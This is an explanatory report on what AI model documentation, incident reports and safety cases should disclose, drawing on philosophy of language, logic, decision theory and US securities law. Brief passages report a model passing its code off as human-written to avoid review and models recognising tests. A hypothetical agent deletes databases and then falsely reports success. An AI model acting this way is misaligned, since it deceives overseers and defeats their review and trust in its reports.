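# Required Contents of AI Model Documentation, Incident Reports and Safety Cases

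## The documents, their readers and the decisions they serve

The companies that build AI models, called developers (or "providers" in EU law), describe them to outsiders in three main kinds of document. Technical documentation explains what a model is for, what data went into it, how it did in tests and where it fails. An incident report describes an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its permitted limits, or sometimes a near miss, which could have caused serious harm but did not. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The European Union and several American states now require some of these documents, and developers publish others by choice.

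Technical documentation ranges from the model card, a short description of a model's intended use, test results and limits, to the system card, a much longer report on safety tests and safeguards that accompanies a major model. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 runs to more than 300 pages. Both products use the same underlying model. Mythos 5 goes to a small number of trusted partners, while Fable 5 is on general release with extra classifiers, programs that detect requests in risky fields such as cybersecurity. When a cybersecurity classifier triggers, an older model, Opus 4.8, takes over, so on such tasks Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8. Technical documentation typically records this kind of product behavior, which a customer could otherwise discover only by trial.

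An incident report needs details that a model description does not, such as a sequence of events, a time of discovery and an account of who was affected. OpenAI's reports on the Hugging Face incident are one example (Hugging Face is a company whose site hosts AI models). In practice the two kinds of document overlap, because some system cards also discuss incidents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains how one of the company's alignment tests relates to the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic's June card includes a smaller incident, in which Claude tried to pass its code off as a human's to avoid a second review.

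Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an example of a safety case. A risk report is a developer's periodic argument about how much risk its models pose. The chapter on misalignment, the possibility that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend, rests on eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that Anthropic has thought of enough of the ways things could go wrong. The chapter then lists limitations and gives an overall assessment of the risk. Such an argument can fail even if every fact in it is correct, because the facts may not support the conclusion.

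### From datasheets to system cards

Modern AI documentation owes much to *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018), which borrowed its idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. It asks a dataset's makers why they made it, what it contains, how they collected it and which tasks it is unfit for. The questions are worded to discourage yes-or-no answers, and the paper warns against treating them as a checklist. In trials at two large technology companies, product teams tended to avoid the questions about law and ethics when these had their own section, so the researchers spread them among the others. On lawyers' advice, they also replaced direct questions about legal compliance with factual ones, which a team could answer without judging its own compliance. Gebru also worked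 on the follow-up about models, *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which was presented at a conference in January 2019. It proposed a record of one or two pages with test results broken down by group, since a good average can hide serious failures for particular groups. One of its examples was a classifier of toxic comments whose first version was poor at telling toxic comments from harmless ones when they contained words such as "gay" or "lesbian".

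A model card describes one model, but many products combine several. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, by Procope, Cheema and colleagues at Meta, therefore proposed a card for the whole system, with a diagram of its parts and a worked example of an input passing through them. In *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022), Meta announced a pilot covering the ranking of posts in Instagram's feed. Meta pointed out that the same kind of image classifier might flag harmful content in one system and help to recommend posts in another, a difference that a card for the classifier alone would miss.

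OpenAI used the name "system card" for a rather different kind of document. The system card appended to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cites model cards and earlier system cards as its inspiration, and it also covers use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. But it focuses on the harm people could do by misusing the model, what testers found and how far the safeguards helped. Anthropic's cards follow this pattern. The label is still a poor guide to the contents. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) counted 22 system cards from Meta, most of them explaining Facebook and Instagram features to general readers, while Microsoft published similar material as "transparency notes" and Google favored model cards.

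### Who reads them, and why

Mitchell and colleagues listed seven kinds of reader for a one- or two-page model card. Five groups of outside readers matter most for a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models), and each group has its own decision to make.

A regulator has to decide whether the developer has met its legal duties and whether to step in. One such regulator is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU rules on general-purpose models. A downstream provider, a company that builds a product on another company's model, has to decide whether the model suits the product and what protections to add. The biology classifiers on Fable 5, for example, could determine whether it suits a laboratory assistant but probably make no difference for a translation tool.

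Outside evaluators, such as the research organization METR and the UK AI Security Institute, decide whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusions and what they should test themselves. They need details that most people would skip. For example, Anthropic ran some tests on Fable 5 with its safeguards and others on Mythos 5 without them, so evaluators need to know which model produced a score to interpret it.

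Affected people may never use the model. A job applicant rejected by an automated system has to decide whether to contest the result, and Mitchell and colleagues hoped that model cards would help such people pursue remedies. Members of the public decide, as customers and voters, how far to trust a company and what rules to support. Few will read 300 pages of documentation, so many depend on people who do. For example, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) follows the section headings of Anthropic's November card and concentrates on what is new.

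No single document serves all these readers well. Winecoff and Bogen (2024) reached this conclusion in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* after reviewing 37 proposed documentation frameworks and 22 studies of how they work in practice. A dense technical report helps researchers but is hard for most other people to follow, while a document that satisfies a compliance department may give little practical guidance to a company deploying the model. One remedy is to write more than one document, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra when it published a shorter safety overview that refers readers to the full system card.

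The same fact can also be vital to one reader and useless to another. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of surveillance. The people watching want a low false negative rate, so that the system seldom misses someone it should detect, while the people being watched want a low false positive rate, so that it seldom picks out someone it should not.

Suppose that 100,000 people walk past a camera, that ten of them are on a police list, and that the system has a false negative rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 1%. The system finds nine of the ten, which is what the police chief wants to know. It also flags about 1,000 people who are not on the list, which matters more to an innocent passer-by. The officer who receives an alert needs to know the share of alerts that are wrong, which here is about 1,000 out of 1,009, or 99%. The officer can't calculate that share from the two error rates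 alone, because it also depends on how rare listed people are in the crowd. Mitchell and colleagues recommend reporting all the error rates and explaining which ones the developer prioritized and why.

### What the developer knows and the reader does not

An outsider can question the public version of a model and study its answers. The developer can also test unreleased versions, watch its own staff use the model and examine the model's internals. For the June card, Anthropic drew on reports from pilot use, a review of training data and measurements of the model's internal activity. It found that Mythos 5 often showed signs of recognizing that it was being tested. These signs did not always appear in what the model wrote, so someone who saw only the text could not have found them all.

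Winecoff and Bogen point out that nobody can tell a model's history from the finished system, including how people labeled its data, which reviews took place and what protections the developer applied. Even the developer can lose these facts if nobody writes them down at the time, because they are hard to reconstruct later.

The developer also chooses what to publish. If it runs a test and leaves out the result, readers cannot tell that anything is missing, so they cannot judge whether the reason for the omission was good. OpenAI stated in the GPT-4 card that the card was not comprehensive and that its examples were "cherry picked" to illustrate particular concerns. Developers often have good reasons for leaving things out. Meta worried that too much detail would help attackers reverse-engineer its systems, and Gebru and colleagues conceded that a datasheet could expose its owner to legal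 risk or reveal proprietary information.

The developer knows most about the model and its past, but less about the places where people will use it. A hospital that builds on a model, for example, will know more about its patients than the developer does. Gebru and colleagues doubted that the makers of a dataset could foresee every use or misuse. OpenAI brought in more than 50 outside experts, in fields from nuclear risk to law, to examine GPT-4 because testing for some of the dangers took specialist knowledge.

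### True, relevant, covered, sufficient

People who argue about whether a document is "transparent" or "complete" often conflate four questions: whether its statements are true, whether its contents are relevant, whether it covers the required items, and whether it is sufficient for a decision.

Truth is the most familiar of these. On June 25, 2026, sixteen days after publishing the Fable 5 card, Anthropic corrected two errors in it. The executive summary gave the alignment risk as "low", while the body of the card gave it as "very low". The card also described a change in the grading of a benchmark called BenchCAD that was not yet in place for the runs that produced the published scores. A careful reader could have caught the first error by comparing the summary with the body, but catching the second would have required the records of the test runs.

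A true statement can be irrelevant to the reader's decision. The same list of corrections includes a switch from British to American spelling, which is accurate but doesn't help anyone decide whether to trust the model. Relevance depends on who is reading and what they are deciding, as the camera example shows.

Coverage is the share of required items on which a document contains something. It is the easiest of the four to check from outside, because the check needs only the document and a list, and the easiest to satisfy with little information. In the June card's section on training data, Anthropic states that it used a proprietary mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, and that it removed duplicates and filtered the material. A reviewer with "training data" on the list could fairly mark that item as covered. Website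 owners can also learn from the section that Anthropic's crawler follows standard instructions about which pages it may collect. But a newspaper could not learn whether its archive is in the data, and a hospital could not learn how well the data represents patients like its own.

Those two readers have faced the question of sufficiency, which is whether a document contains enough for the decision at hand. A document can meet the other three criteria and still fail this one. When OpenAI revised the GPT-6 Astra card in September 2026, it added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

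Suppose a developer truthfully reports 1,000 test runs without a failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a record is (1 − *p*)^1000, which stays above 5% as long as *p* is below about 0.3%. At the usual 95% confidence level, then, the tests cannot rule out a failure rate of nearly 0.3%, which would mean almost 3,000 failures a day in a product that handles a million requests daily. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in use as in testing, which is doubtful for a model that can often tell the two apart. A thousand clean runs might be enough for someone choosing a tool to draft emails, but they are little help to a regulator asking whether a rare failure could do serious harm.

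## Tests of relevance from the philosophy of language and logic

Whether a document contains enough for its reader depends on which facts bear on the reader's decision. Philosophers, linguists and decision theorists have proposed several ways to identify these facts, mostly with conversation, proof or gambling in mind. An invented case shows how they differ. A developer runs ten tests for a dangerous capability, and its safety report contains the sentence "Three tests found no dangerous capability" but nothing about the other seven. The sentence is true, but the reader doesn't know that the other tests exist. Those tests may also have found nothing, may have found the capability, or may have broken down before giving a result.

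### What the sentence leads a reader to believe

In *Logic and Conversation*, H. P. Grice (1975) observed that people in conversation usually share some purpose and expect each other to contribute what it requires at that stage. He called this the cooperative principle and spelled it out in maxims. Under the maxims of quantity, a speaker should be as informative as the purpose requires, and no more. The maxim of relation is "Be relevant". Other maxims concern truth, evidence and clarity. Grice compared conversation to mending a car together. If the job needs four screws, a good helper passes four, rather than two or six.

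Listeners can use these expectations to work out more than the speaker said, and Grice calls what they work out in this way implicature. Suppose a woman planning a trip asks a man where a friend lives, and he answers, "Somewhere in the South of France". The answer is less informative than she needs, and she has no reason to think he is being unhelpful, so she concludes that he doesn't know the town. He knows that she can work this out and does nothing to stop her, so he has conveyed it without saying it.

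A reader of the safety report can reason in the same way. She wants to know what the testing found, so she expects the developer to have mentioned the results of any other tests. She concludes that there were only three tests and that all of them came out clean. Her conclusion is false even though the sentence is true. Grice's theory allows for this because an implicature is not part of what the speaker literally said. A fact-checker who reads the report one sentence at a time will therefore pass this one.

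Linguists call one family of these inferences scalar implicature. A speaker who uses a weaker word, such as "some", instead of a stronger one, such as "all", suggests that the stronger one would be false, so "some of the guests left" suggests that not all of them did. Numbers often work the same way. Suppose a developer ran ten tests, seven of which found a dangerous capability, and reported that "three tests found no dangerous capability". The scalar implicature is that no more than three tests had this result, which is true. The sentence misleads because it omits the total, so the reader assumes that only three tests were run. If the developer had written "some of our tests found no dangerous capability", the reader would have immediately wondered about the rest.

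Grice's best-known example of an omission differs from the developer's because the writer intends the reader to notice it. A tutor writes a reference for a pupil who has applied for a philosophy job, and mentions only the pupil's excellent English and regular attendance. The reader knows that the tutor must have a view of the pupil's philosophy and concludes that it is a poor one. Grice called this flouting the maxim of quantity, because the tutor breaks it so openly that the reader can infer the message from the omission. He noted that a speaker who breaks a maxim quietly is liable to mislead, as the developer did. The developer could instead have opted out, and canceled the false inference, by adding one sentence saying that it ran ten tests and would not publish seven of them for security reasons.

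The weak point of this test is the word "required". Grice tied it to the purposes of the exchange but gave no method for determining those purposes, and he admitted that he found questions about the different kinds of relevance "exceedingly difficult". His maxims also do not help rank two omissions.

Wilson and Sperber (2004), in *Relevance Theory*, kept the idea that what people say raises expectations but replaced the cooperative principle and the maxims with a trade-off. Information is more relevant to someone the more worthwhile conclusions she can draw from it, and less relevant the more effort it takes her. Their example is Mary, who dislikes most meat, is allergic to chicken, and rings her host to ask what is for dinner. "We are serving meat" would be relevant to her, but "We are serving chicken" is more relevant, because she can draw all the same conclusions from it and more. The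 host could also say "Either we are serving chicken or 7² − 3 is not 46", which is logically equivalent to "We are serving chicken" but less relevant, because Mary has to do a sum before she learns about the chicken.

By this standard, the developer has little excuse for writing "three tests" instead of "three of our ten tests". The longer version takes hardly more effort to read, and it changes what the reader can conclude. Only true conclusions count as worthwhile, so any false reassurance the reader takes from the shorter version doesn't make that version more relevant. Nor can the developer make up for the omission by putting all ten results somewhere in several thousand pages of raw logs, because few readers would make the effort to find them.

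Wilson and Sperber describe relevance as comparative. One statement is more relevant than another if it has more effect for the same effort, or the same effect for less effort, but the two often can't be ranked when one is both more useful and more work to process. A bigger problem with holding a developer to this standard is that, in their account, an audience may expect the most relevant statement compatible with the speaker's abilities *and preferences*. A developer that would prefer not to discuss seven of its tests could omit them consistently with the theory, which explains how people understand each other but offers little guidance on their obligations.

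### Relevant to which question?

Roberts (2012), in *Information structure in discourse*, centers her theory on the reader's question. She treats a conversation as a game in which the players take up questions, sometimes unspoken, and try to answer them. The question they are currently trying to answer is the question under discussion. A statement is relevant if it gives at least a partial answer to that question, which means it settles whether at least one of the possible answers is true or false. A complete answer settles all of them. A further question is relevant if it belongs to a strategy for answering the question under discussion. For example, "What did Hilary eat?" and "What did Robin eat?" are parts of "Who ate what?"

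The question "What did the developer's tests find?" breaks into ten smaller questions, one for each test. The developer reports results for three of the tests. Each of the seven missing results would partly answer the whole question, so all seven are relevant. But if the question is "Did these three tests find anything?", the developer's sentence is a complete answer. Whether the missing results are relevant therefore depends entirely on who picks the question. In Roberts's game, the players have to accept a question before it governs the conversation. Readers of a published report can't accept or reject the question, so the developer can answer a narrower one than they have in mind.

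Roberts's definition has a harder problem with the question a regulator cares about most, which is whether the model is dangerous. Tests miss some dangers and raise some false alarms, so strictly speaking no result rules out either yes or no. Under the definition, even seven positive results would be irrelevant, which can't be right.

Warstadt and Agha's *Testing Bayesian measures of relevance in discourse* (2022) gives an everyday example of the same failure. If someone asks whether it is going to rain, the reply "It's cloudy" is plainly relevant, yet it is compatible with both rain and no rain. Other linguists had already suggested counting a statement as relevant if it shifts the probabilities of the answers. To test this idea, Warstadt and Agha wrote 150 short dialogues around ten yes-or-no questions. In one, a burglar asks an accomplice whether anyone is inside a house, and the replies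 range from "The whole family is inside the house" to "There's a light on" to the useless "The house has two entrances". Participants used sliders to rate how likely a "yes" was before and after the reply, and how helpful the reply was. Their ratings spread over the whole scale instead of falling into the relevant and irrelevant groups that the all-or-nothing theory predicts.

The experiment did less to show how to measure a shift in belief. One candidate, entropy reduction, scores a reply by how much uncertainty it removes, and uncertainty is greatest when the odds are even. If a positive test raises a regulator's estimate of the chance of danger from 10% to 47%, her uncertainty rises from 0.47 bits to almost 1, so this measure gives the alarming result a negative score. Another candidate, Kullback-Leibler divergence, scores how far the probabilities have moved and gives the same result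 0.65 bits. But it can rank a surprising hint above a definite answer that confirms what the listener expected. Warstadt and Agha found that both measures predicted people's judgments less well than the simple difference between the probability before and after. Hartzell (2025), in *Representing Relevance*, has since argued from six axioms for a symmetrical version of the divergence. A fact can apparently be relevant by shifting belief, but it seems too early to say which measure of the shift is right.

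### Is the developer a cooperative speaker?

All this may seem naive, because the developer wants approval while the regulator wants to find out what is wrong with the model. The regulator may therefore have no reason to read the developer's report as if it were written to help her.

Grice's cooperative principle requires only that speakers share an immediate aim. He remarked that two people may mend a car together although each means to drive off and leave the other stranded. Roberts likewise holds that language is cooperative "even when we're using it to compete". A developer seeking approval needs the regulator to understand and believe its report, so it relies on her ordinary habits of reading. Wilson and Sperber's account doesn't assume cooperation at all. They point out that even a deceptive speaker wants his audience to assume that what he says is worth their attention, since otherwise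 they would ignore him. The sentence about three tests misleads because readers bring these expectations to it.

Still, the objection has some force. Grice explained the tutor's letter by asking why someone who wished to be uncooperative would write at all. A developer may write because the law requires it. An experienced regulator may therefore read "three tests" as "at least three tests, and these are the ones they chose to mention". The omission doesn't mislead her, but she has learned very little and will have to ask for more. Wilson and Sperber's theory explains her reading better than Grice's. On their reading of Grice, a speaker who gives too little can only imply that he is *unable* to give more, whereas their theory lets the audience conclude that he is either unable or unwilling.

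A customer, by contrast, seldom knows how many tests are normal and has nobody to ask. The same sentence can mislead the customer but only annoy the regulator, so whether it is misleading depends on the reader. Even when a reader's inference is reasonable, the developer may not have a duty to prevent it. The law has its own rules on half-truths for deciding this.

### Premises that do no work

A safety report is an argument as well as a message, but classical logic doesn't settle which facts belong in it. An argument is valid if the premises can't be true while the conclusion is false. Adding a premise to a valid argument never makes it invalid, because the extra premise can't create a case in which the old ones are true and the conclusion false. The premises also don't have to be about the same thing as the conclusion. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relevance Logic*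 has the premise that the moon is made of green cheese and the conclusion that either it is raining in Ecuador now or it is not. The argument is valid because the conclusion can't be false.

The classical reading of "if" has the same tolerance. On this reading, "if *p* then *q*" is true whenever *p* is false or *q* is true, so *p* → (*q* → *p*) is always true. For example, if a model passed its tests, then "if the office canteen serves fish on Fridays, the model passed its tests" is also true, even though the canteen's menu has no bearing on the tests.

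Alan Anderson and Nuel Belnap developed relevance logic to exclude such cases. Under their variable-sharing condition, a formula *A* → *B* can be a theorem only if *A* and *B* share at least one propositional variable, a letter standing for a whole statement. This rules out the example of the moon and Ecuador. The condition is necessary for relevance but not sufficient. In the canteen example, *p* → (*q* → *p*) meets the condition because *p* appears on both sides, even though the fish has nothing to do with the tests. To exclude this formula, relevance logicians also require that a proof actually use its premises, and a proof that the model passed would not use the premise about the fish.

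In a safety report, this works as a test for padding, because a reviewer can ask which step of the argument uses each fact. The statement about three clean tests passes, since the case for safety depends on it. But a reviewer can't find the seven missing tests this way, because they are not among the premises. Variable sharing doesn't help either. Let *t* stand for "test 4 found the capability" and *d* for "the model is dangerous". The two share no variable, yet any regulator would want to know *t*. A further premise about how reliable test 4 is connects them.

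J. Michael Dunn proposed an interpretation of relevance logic that comes closer. On this interpretation, one piece of information is relevant to another in a given context if the first and the context together yield the second. He linked this to what Wilson and Sperber call a contextual implication, a conclusion that follows from new information and background together but from neither alone. For example, a traveler who sees her train arrive must also know the timetable to conclude that the train is late. The number of tests is a background fact like the timetable. A reader who knows that the developer ran ten tests can conclude from the three clean results that seven are unaccounted for.

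### Facts that undo an inference

It is reasonable to infer from three clean tests that a model is safe, but more information could overturn that inference, which cannot happen to a valid deduction. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic, meaning that a new premise can take away a conclusion. The philosopher John Pollock analyzed it, in *Justification and Defeat* and elsewhere, in terms of prima facie reasons, which create a presumption in favor of a conclusion, and their defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to deny the conclusion. An undercutting defeater, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, is a reason to doubt that "the usual relationship between the premises and the conclusion" holds in the case at hand.

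If four of the unreported tests found the capability, those results are rebutting defeaters. Suppose instead that the developer looked at all ten results before choosing which three to publish. This undercuts the inference, because three results chosen that way don't support the conclusion as three unselected results would, but it isn't evidence that the model is dangerous.

A hypothetical example shows how much it can matter which test results a developer chooses to publish. Suppose each test catches 80% of dangerous models and the tests err independently. A dangerous model would pass three tests chosen in advance only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). A developer that ran ten tests on that model would have at least three clean results to publish about 32% of the time. The difference would be smaller if the tests shared blind spots, as tests by one team probably would.

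Defeaters can themselves be defeated. For example, test 4 may have found the capability, and the developer may then have discarded the result after discovering a bug in the test. The bug may be a good reason to discard it. But on Pollock's account, a conclusion is warranted only if the argument for it survives all such defeaters, given everything one knows. A reader can't check that unless the developer discloses both the result and the bug.

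This test fits the ten-test case better than the other logical tests do, but it doesn't measure how strong a defeater is. A single odd answer in ten thousand runs is some reason to deny that the model is safe, so a developer that listed every defeater it could think of would never finish.

### All of the evidence

Rudolf Carnap's *On Inductive Logic* defines the degree of confirmation, c(*h*, *e*), as a logical relation that measures how strongly evidence *e* supports a hypothesis *h*. The relation doesn't require *e* to include everything one knows, so a developer could correctly calculate how strongly three clean tests confirm a hypothesis even if it knew of other results.

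With the same error rates and a 10% initial chance of danger, the chance of danger falls to about 0.1% if the three clean tests are all the evidence. If the other seven tests found the capability, the chance given all ten is above 99.9%. Both figures are correct for the evidence they use. Eagle (2023), in *Probability and Inductive Logic*, distinguishes incremental support, which evidence gives a hypothesis by raising its probability, from overall support, which is the hypothesis's probability given the total evidence. The three clean results give incremental support to the claim that the model is safe, even when the overall support for that claim is close to nil.

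Carnap needed an extra rule to determine which figure a person should act on. This rule, the requirement of total evidence, is to use all the relevant evidence available to you. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, he placed it in the methodology of induction, as a rule for using inductive logic rather than a theorem of it. Schurz's *The requirement of total evidence* defends the rule with a proof by the statistician I. J. Good that a person who looks at free evidence before acting can expect to do at least as well as one who ignores it. The paper also discusses an apparent conflict with rules against discrimination, which concern facts such as a job applicant's sex.

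A developer violates the requirement of total evidence if it bases its own confidence on only three of the ten tests it ran. The requirement is much less useful for faulting a report that omits the other seven. It applies to whoever is forming the belief, and a regulator meets it by considering everything in the report, because the omitted tests are not part of her evidence. A further duty to pass on everything the developer knows would be impossible to fulfill. Limiting that duty to relevant information would bring back the original problem of deciding what is relevant.

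### What a fact is worth to someone deciding

Decision theorists start from what the reader is going to do. The value of a piece of information is

E[max over acts of expected utility given the result] − max over acts of expected utility now.

The first term is how well the reader can expect to do if she sees the result and then picks the best act. The second is how well she can expect to do if she picks the best act without seeing the result. Good's proof shows that the difference is never negative if the information is free.

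Suppose a regulator must either allow a model or hold it back, and the model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Allowing a dangerous model causes a loss of 100, holding back a safe one causes a loss of 20, and the other two outcomes cause no loss. She can order one test, which catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones.

| What she knows | Chance of this result | Chance of danger | Expected cost of allowing | Expected cost of holding back |
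|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | – | 10% | 10 | 18 |
| Positive result | 17% | 47% | 47.1 | 10.6 |
| Negative result | 83% | 2.4% | 2.4 | 19.5 |

Without the test, she should allow the model, at an expected loss of 10. There is an 8% chance that the model is dangerous and the test flags it, and a 9% chance that the model is safe but the test flags it anyway. So a positive result turns up 17% of the time, and the model is dangerous in 8 of those 17 cases, or 47%. Holding the model back then has a much lower expected loss than allowing it, so a positive result changes her decision. After a negative result she still allows the model, which is now less likely to be dangerous.

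Her expected cost with the test is 0.17 × 10.6 + 0.83 × 2.4, or about 3.8. The test therefore saves her about 6.2, so she should be willing to pay up to that much for it.

Her two options have the same expected loss when the chance of danger is one in six, or 16.7%, so a result matters to her only if it can move her estimate across that threshold. A sloppy test that still catches 80% of dangerous models but flags 60% of safe ones would raise the chance of danger to 12.9% after a positive result and lower it to 5.3% after a negative one. She would allow the model either way. Her expected loss is therefore 10 with or without the test, and the result is worth nothing to her, although it shifts her beliefs and would have counted as relevant for that reason. Another regulator, who would lose only 10 by holding back a safe model, has a threshold of 9.1%, and the same test is worth 1.6 to that regulator.

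The number of tests in the developer's report can be valuable to a regulator even if it wouldn't change her decision by itself, because knowing it lets her ask for the results she hasn't seen. Suppose she believes the three clean tests were the only ones, puts the chance of danger at about 0.1%, and allows the model. If she then learns that there were ten, and assumes that the developer would have published any three clean results it had, the chance rises to about 3.5%. This is still far below her threshold, so the number is worthless on a narrow view of relevance. But she can now ask for the other seven results, and on the same assumptions seeing them would cut her expected loss from about 3.5 to 0.1.

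This is the most exact of the tests and the most demanding. Nobody has trustworthy figures for the chance that a frontier model is dangerous or for how much harm it would do if it were. The developer would also have to know in advance what its readers are deciding, which differs from reader to reader. A developer can easily abuse the method by applying it to one fact at a time. One positive result from the sloppy test raises the regulator's probability that the model is dangerous to 12.9%, and a second raises it to 16.5%, neither of which changes her decision. A third raises it to 20.8%, and she should then hold the model back. A developer that considered each result separately could leave out all three, on the ground that none would change her decision by itself.

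### Questions to ask about an omission

These theories suggest some questions to ask when judging an omission. They are not settled law, and a statute may require more or less than they would.

- Who is reading, what is that person deciding, and did the developer answer that person's question or an easier one?
- What would such a reader naturally conclude from the words on the page, and does the developer know that conclusion to be false?
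- Does the missing fact give a reason to doubt the conclusion itself, or to doubt that the published evidence supports it in the usual way? How the developer selected its results belongs here, even if every result is accurate.
- Could the fact change what the reader does, either by itself or together with everything else left out? Asking for more information counts as doing something.
- If the fact does appear somewhere, could this reader find it with the time and knowledge she has?
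- If the developer had a good reason to withhold the fact, did it at least tell the reader that it was withholding something?

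## Material facts and half-truths in securities law

Courts were deciding which omissions matter long before anyone documented an AI model, and American securities law has the most developed rules. A company that sells shares to the public must file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the stock market, and investors can sue a company that misleads them. The key concept is materiality. A fact is material, roughly, if a reasonable investor would consider it important. This avoids a problem that troubled the philosophers, because the law specifies that the reader is an investor deciding whether to buy, sell or hold a share, or how to vote it.

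### The total mix

The modern definition of a material fact comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). In 1969 National Industries bought 34% of TSC and put five nominees on TSC's ten-member board. The two companies then asked TSC's shareholders to approve a sale of TSC's assets to National. Northway, a shareholder, sued them for leaving important facts out of the document they sent to shareholders. An appeals court agreed with Northway, holding that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder *might* consider it important.

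The Supreme Court thought this bar too low, because managers afraid of lawsuits would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". It required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important. The fact doesn't have to be one that would have changed her vote, as long as it would have mattered in her deliberations or, as the Court also put it, "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information" she had. This standard is looser than a value-of-information test, which assigns zero value to any fact that couldn't change a decision.

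The total mix includes whatever the company has already disclosed. TSC and National did not disclose that National's president chaired TSC's board. But they had disclosed National's 34% stake, its five nominees on TSC's board and their jobs at National, so the Court would not say the chairmanship was obviously important.

Another omission was harder to judge. The document reported that an investment bank considered the terms fair, partly because shareholders would receive a "substantial premium" over the market price. It left out a later letter in which the bank valued part of the payment, warrants to buy National's shares, at about $3.50 each, below their market price of $5.25. The appeals court calculated that the lower figure cut the premium on TSC's common stock from 22% to 2%, and concluded that the companies had disclosed the favorable opinion but omitted the unfavorable valuation.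 The Supreme Court was less sure, because the bank had apparently assumed the lower value when it called the terms fair, and the premium was still 14% at share prices from a month earlier. The Court left the question for a trial.

### Events that may never happen

Many facts in a safety report concern harms that may never occur. The U.S. Supreme Court dealt with uncertain events in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Basic publicly denied three times in 1977 and 1978 that it was negotiating a merger. It accepted a merger offer in December 1978, and people who had sold their shares after the first denial sued. Basic argued that merger talks are not material until the two sides agree on price and structure. The Court rejected this argument because investors can understand that talks may fail. It held that materiality depends on both how probable an event is and how much it would affect the company.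 A merger that would end a small company's existence can therefore be material even when it is unlikely. The Court added that a company's wish for secrecy does not affect whether a fact is material, although it may affect whether the company has to disclose the fact yet.

Suppose a listed company sells an AI agent that manages customers' databases. In 3 of 2,000 test runs, the agent deleted the database and then reported that the job had succeeded. The company's engineers think there is a 5% chance that this will happen to a large customer and force the company to withdraw the product. If the agent brings in 40% of the company's revenue, the expected loss is 2% of revenue and the worst case would badly hurt shareholders, so the failure is probably material. At a conglomerate that gets only 0.1% of its revenue from the same agent, the expected loss is 0.005% and the failure is probably immaterial,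 even though customers' data is in just as much danger. Multiplying the probability by the share of revenue is a simplification, because the Court gave no formula.

The conglomerate might even be able to deny the failure without breaking the SEC's main antifraud rule, Rule 10b-5. In *Basic*, the Court held that a false statement violates the rule only if the fact it misrepresents is material.

### Silence and half-truths

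A company doesn't have to disclose every material fact. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), a unanimous Supreme Court distinguished half-truths from pure omissions. Macquarie owned a business that stored products including a high-sulfur fuel oil. In 2016 the International Maritime Organization adopted a limit on sulfur in ships' fuel that ruled out most uses of this oil from 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public offering documents. When it announced in 2018 that customers were renting less storage, its share price fell by about 41%. Moab, an investor, argued that Macquarie had broken Item 303, an SEC rule that requires companies to describe known trends likely to affect their income, and that this alone was enough for a lawsuit under Rule 10b-5.

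The Court disagreed. The relevant part of Rule 10b-5 bans both false statements and omissions that make a company's statements misleading, so a shareholder has to point to a statement. The Court compared a pure omission to a child who doesn't tell his parents he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to a child who tells them he had dessert.

Suppose the company with the database agent publishes an annual report that covers the agent's price and customers but contains nothing about its testing or reliability. Months later, the agent wipes a bank's records and the company's share price halves. Shareholders who bought in the meantime can't sue under this part of the rule, even if the test failures were material, because the omission didn't make any sentence in the report misleading. The SEC could still take action if one of its rules required the company to disclose the failures.

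Now suppose the report includes the sentence "We tested our agent rigorously, in 2,000 runs, before releasing it". This may be true, but a reader would infer, as Grice described, that the runs went well. The company left out a qualifying fact, the three deleted databases, so the sentence is a half-truth and the shareholders have part of a case. They would also have to prove, among other things, that the company acted with intent to deceive or something close to it. A vaguer boast, such as "Safety is our highest priority", would be harder to sue over. The Court declined to say exactly when a statement becomes a half-truth, or what counts as a statement.

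The law is stricter about registration statements, the documents that companies file before offering securities to the public. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the company simply left out a required fact.

In *The Supreme Court's Macquarie Infrastructure Decision*, the law firm Labaton warned that the ruling could encourage companies to stay silent on troubling topics. It suggested that investors may have to rely on analysts to ask pointed questions and draw out answers that can support a lawsuit. The ruling gives AI developers a perverse incentive to publish nothing, because a 300-page system card contains hundreds of statements that an omission could turn into half-truths. Silence is the safer choice unless a rule requires developers to disclose particular facts and someone enforces it.

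### Four business days

The SEC adopted a rule of this kind for cybersecurity in 2023. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). The report must cover the nature, scope and timing of the incident, and its likely impact on the company, including its finances. The four days start when the company decides that the incident is material, which may be well after it discovers the break-in, but the rule requires it to decide without unreasonable delay. A company that discovers an intrusion on June 1, 2026 and decides on Friday, June 12 that it is material has until Thursday, June 18 to report it.

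An attack on an AI company's own systems could fall under this rule, but the three deletions in testing would not, because nobody broke in and no customer lost data. Merken and Scarcella conclude that a company that discovers alarming behavior in testing may have no clear duty to make it public unless there is also a data breach, an effect on investors, harm to consumers or an industry reporting rule.

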